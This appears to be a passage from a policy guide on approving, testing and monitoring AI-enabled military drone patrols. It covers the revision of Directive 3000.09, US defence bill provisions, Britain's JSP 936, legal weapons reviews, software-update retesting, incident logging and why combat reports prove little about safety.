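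On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. As of 5 December, the latest public version found is from January 2023, but the rules may have changed since then. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Congress could learn of a new version of Directive 3000.09 before the public does, because the defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to it. A supplier should ask in writing which version applies to its contract.

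### The Senate's proposals

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would put much of the directive into law. Liang (2026) lists the main provisions in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and a central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

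The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying how much is appropriate. Its list of features is still an improvement, because an evaluator can check for a target record but can't measure "appropriate". The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), a summary of the bill on which the Senate text is largely based, adds a two-tier classification of systems by risk.

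None of this is law yet. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House committee's draft required the Pentagon to update the directive but left it more discretion, and also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 23 July, supporters in the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the bill (BillTrack50, 2026). Congress was still negotiating a final version on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*). Democrats will take over both chambers in January (Legal 500, 2026, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*), and any bill the present Congress has not passed by then will lapse.

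### British rules and legal review

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main rules for AI in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. They apply to AI across defence, so they would cover a British base's drone patrol even if it carried only cameras. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks early, refer serious ones to more senior people, and keep testing and documenting the system throughout its life.

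Project teams also have to apply five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. For the patrol, "understanding" would mean showing that operators know when the recognition software tends to fail, and "bias and harm mitigation" would include checking whether it mislabels some groups of people more often than others. The project team has to propose and justify an acceptable error rate and a maximum number of drones per operator, because JSP 936 doesn't set either.

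Weapons also need a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the protocol. The United States has not, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when its forces acquire or modify autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

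To judge whether a drone team can distinguish soldiers from civilians, lawyers need its error rates in the places where it will operate. A team that is lawful to use against tanks in an empty desert may be unlawful to use in a town, so the lawyers may set limits on its use. These limits should be included in the operating conditions in the assurance case. Even after a favourable review, commanders still have to assess whether each attack is lawful. Lawyers should also examine any arrangement that uses a camera drone's reports to select targets.

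### The pressure to approve faster

Slow approval can lead to deaths too. Suppose the base's guards notice 60% of intruders on their own and 85% with the patrol. If two people a month try to get in, a six-month delay lets about three more through unnoticed. If approval takes a long time, the jammers used to test the team may also be out of date by the time it is approved.

Defense Secretary Hegseth made this argument in a memorandum of 28 September on counter-drone equipment. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must now treat delays in handling requests as operational risks. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, every approval step gets an owner and a deadline. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material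 change creates new risk, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.

Much of this is reasonable, because a second identical review adds time and very little safety. But "the same use" should be read strictly, because a patrol that another service cleared for a desert base may not be able to recognise people in snow. The ten-day limit will help only if the test results are good enough for lawyers to reach a decision.

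Relying on little evidence is also risky. After 30 patrols without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 10%, by the 3/n rule. With four patrols a night, that would mean a failure every two or three nights. An unwatched stretch of fence would leave the base little worse off than before it had drones, but a report that led to shooting at guards would be worse than having no patrol.

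The base can therefore approve these functions separately. After a short trial, the drones could watch the fence and alert the guards, with reports to the armed unit switched off. At four patrols a night, the base would have records from 300 patrols after 75 nights and could then reconsider. Hegseth's memorandum allows such interim approvals for counter-drone systems when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The approval should expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it based on the new evidence, because without an end date nobody has much reason to review it.

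### Who tests and who can refuse

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic testing and approves the test plans of major programmes. The Senate draft would make this office responsible for checking that autonomous systems work against adaptive enemies. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

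AI oversight is also understaffed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, questioned officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February. UA.News' *GAO* adds that 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage, but not knowing who will monitor a weapon is a serious gap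 in any project.

Those who promote drones can also influence how the Pentagon tests them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the office preparing the new Autonomous Warfare Command can shape testing priorities and is developing a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The October 2027 deadline that Vincent reports gives the office's leaders an incentive to choose tests that finish quickly.

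When a commander at the base wants the patrol, an evaluator outside that commander's chain of command should decide whether the evidence supports the claim. The commander may still appeal to a more senior officer, who then signs for the risk by name. Hegseth's memorandum requires a signed explanation for every refusal. Officials will find it easier to approve if approvals need no explanation, so the base should require signed reasons for approvals too. Operators also need the right to refuse, for example when the wind is above the limit or no colleague is on call.

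### After a software update

An approval covers the version that evaluators tested. Under Directive 3000.09, later changes need further testing to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. The supplier should not decide whether a change requires a new review, because it would have to pay for the delay.

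Repeating every test after every update is impractical. The patrol flies about 120 times a month, so if the supplier updates the software monthly, no version will reach 300 live patrols. Engineers have to explain why any earlier evidence they rely on still applies. If an update changes only the screen layout, the braking tests still hold, but the operators need to repeat the planted-error test. They also need to repeat it if an update changes the recognition software, because they have learned to spot the old version's mistakes and may miss new ones.

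An update can improve average performance and still make the patrol more dangerous. For example, a new version might miss 6% of people instead of 10% but start labelling guards in rain capes as intruders. The base should test every new version on a fixed set of past incidents and difficult images, along with some that the supplier has never seen, and require it to pass before use.

A team can also fail because its drones run different software versions. If four drones score tasks out of 20 after an update and the other four still score them out of 10, the updated drones will win nearly every auction and leave their own stretches unwatched. The drones' software should block takeoff when versions are mixed, unless evaluators have tested that mixture. Engineers should keep the previous approved version ready to restore.

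AI now writes much of the code in such updates. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September require people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. A buyer should ask for that record with each update. If a model is later found to introduce a particular kind of bug, the buyer can then identify which drones may have it.

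### What to record and when to stop

A log should let an investigator reconstruct what a person knew when making a decision. For each target report, it should record the image on the screen, the label, the observations behind the label, the guards' displayed positions and the age of each piece of information. It should also record the software version, the number of requests waiting, and the times at which the request arrived and the operator opened and answered it. The log should store what the screen displayed, because an operator's map can freeze while the database stays correct. Once a month, someone who was not on shift should replay 20 randomly chosen decisions. If the records can't explain one of them, the engineers need to fix the log.

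The source and date of background information also matter. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NDTV reports that an estimated 120 children were killed. Neither account establishes whether AI contributed. A log of when someone last verified the label, and who saw it before the strike, would help investigators find out.

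Most of the other records are useful only as rates. The patrol's eight drones each fly four one-hour patrols a night, or 960 drone-hours in a 30-day month.

| What to record | What to compare it with | What could prompt an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval times | The minimum time needed to read a report | Fast approvals become more common late in the shift |
| Overrides, with a reason for each | The number of decisions the software made | One drone or one operator accounts for most of them |
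| Near misses in the air | Drone-hours, and the simulator's prediction | Five in a month when the simulator predicted one |
| Lost links | Drone-hours, place and time | 30 in a month when the trials suggested 19 |
| Drift from tested conditions | The weather, clothing and crowds in the trials | More people stay "unidentified" than in the trials |

If links are lost independently and the true average is 19 a month, 30 or more will be lost in only about 1% of months. Jamming produces clusters, so engineers should also check whether the losses happened in the same place or the same hour. Near misses give even earlier warning. If the simulator's prediction of one near miss a month were right, five or more would occur in fewer than one month in 250.

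Near misses also happen on the ground. If the guard post stops a false report that the operator had approved, nobody gets hurt, but both the software and the operator have failed. The base should investigate such a case almost as thoroughly as a shooting, because next time the guard post may fail to stop the false report.

Drift can involve changes in people as well as weather. Guards may get new uniforms, or operators may lose the habit of searching images themselves. A section of the Senate's draft would have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects essential skills. Every few months, the base could check operators' search skills by having them search recorded video without the software's labels.

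Bases should share their incident reports. The patrol flies about 1,460 times a year. If a fault appears once in 2,000 patrols, one base has about an even chance of never seeing it in a given year, while ten bases with the same software would together see it about seven times. The Senate's proposed repository could reveal such faults, provided operators can report their own mistakes without expecting punishment.

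Before the first patrol, the commander should also write down what would end permission to fly. A collision, a report sent without approval or a failed log should ground the whole team. If the operator approves a report about a guard, the base can switch off reports to the armed unit while the drones keep watching the fence. Any operator may stop the patrol, but only the person who approved it should restart it, and only after the evaluator has examined the cause.

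### Why combat reports prove so little

Suppliers often offer combat use as evidence of safety, but public reports usually lack the numbers needed to judge it. For example, Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) cites a United Nations report that drone strikes caused more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, or over 1,100 people. The figures do not include the number of strikes or separate semi-autonomous drones from piloted ones, so nobody can use them to calculate an error rate or tell whether autonomy increased or reduced the harm.

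Manufacturers' figures have the same weakness. If a company publishes videos of 40 hits, its drones' success rate could be 80% over 50 missions or 10% over 400. A hit also doesn't prove that the drone chose the right target, or that it would have stopped if ordered to.

Combatants have reasons to exaggerate or conceal what a weapon can do. The claim that Russia's V2U can select and attack targets without an operator comes from Ukrainian intelligence. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had autonomously attacked retreating forces in Libya. Their manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions. Wreckage alone may not settle such a dispute because, as Just Security points out, a force can use a weapon with more human control than its technology requires.

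Much of the remaining evidence is secret. Senior American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Armed forces have good reason to hide how often their drones lose contact or attack decoys, since an enemy could exploit the figures.

A buyer can ask the supplier for combat records in confidence. The request should cover every launch in a given period, including those that failed. For each launch, the records should show whether a person had selected the target, whether contact held, what the drone struck and how anyone verified it. If the supplier can't provide this, combat use should not count as evidence of safety in the assurance case.
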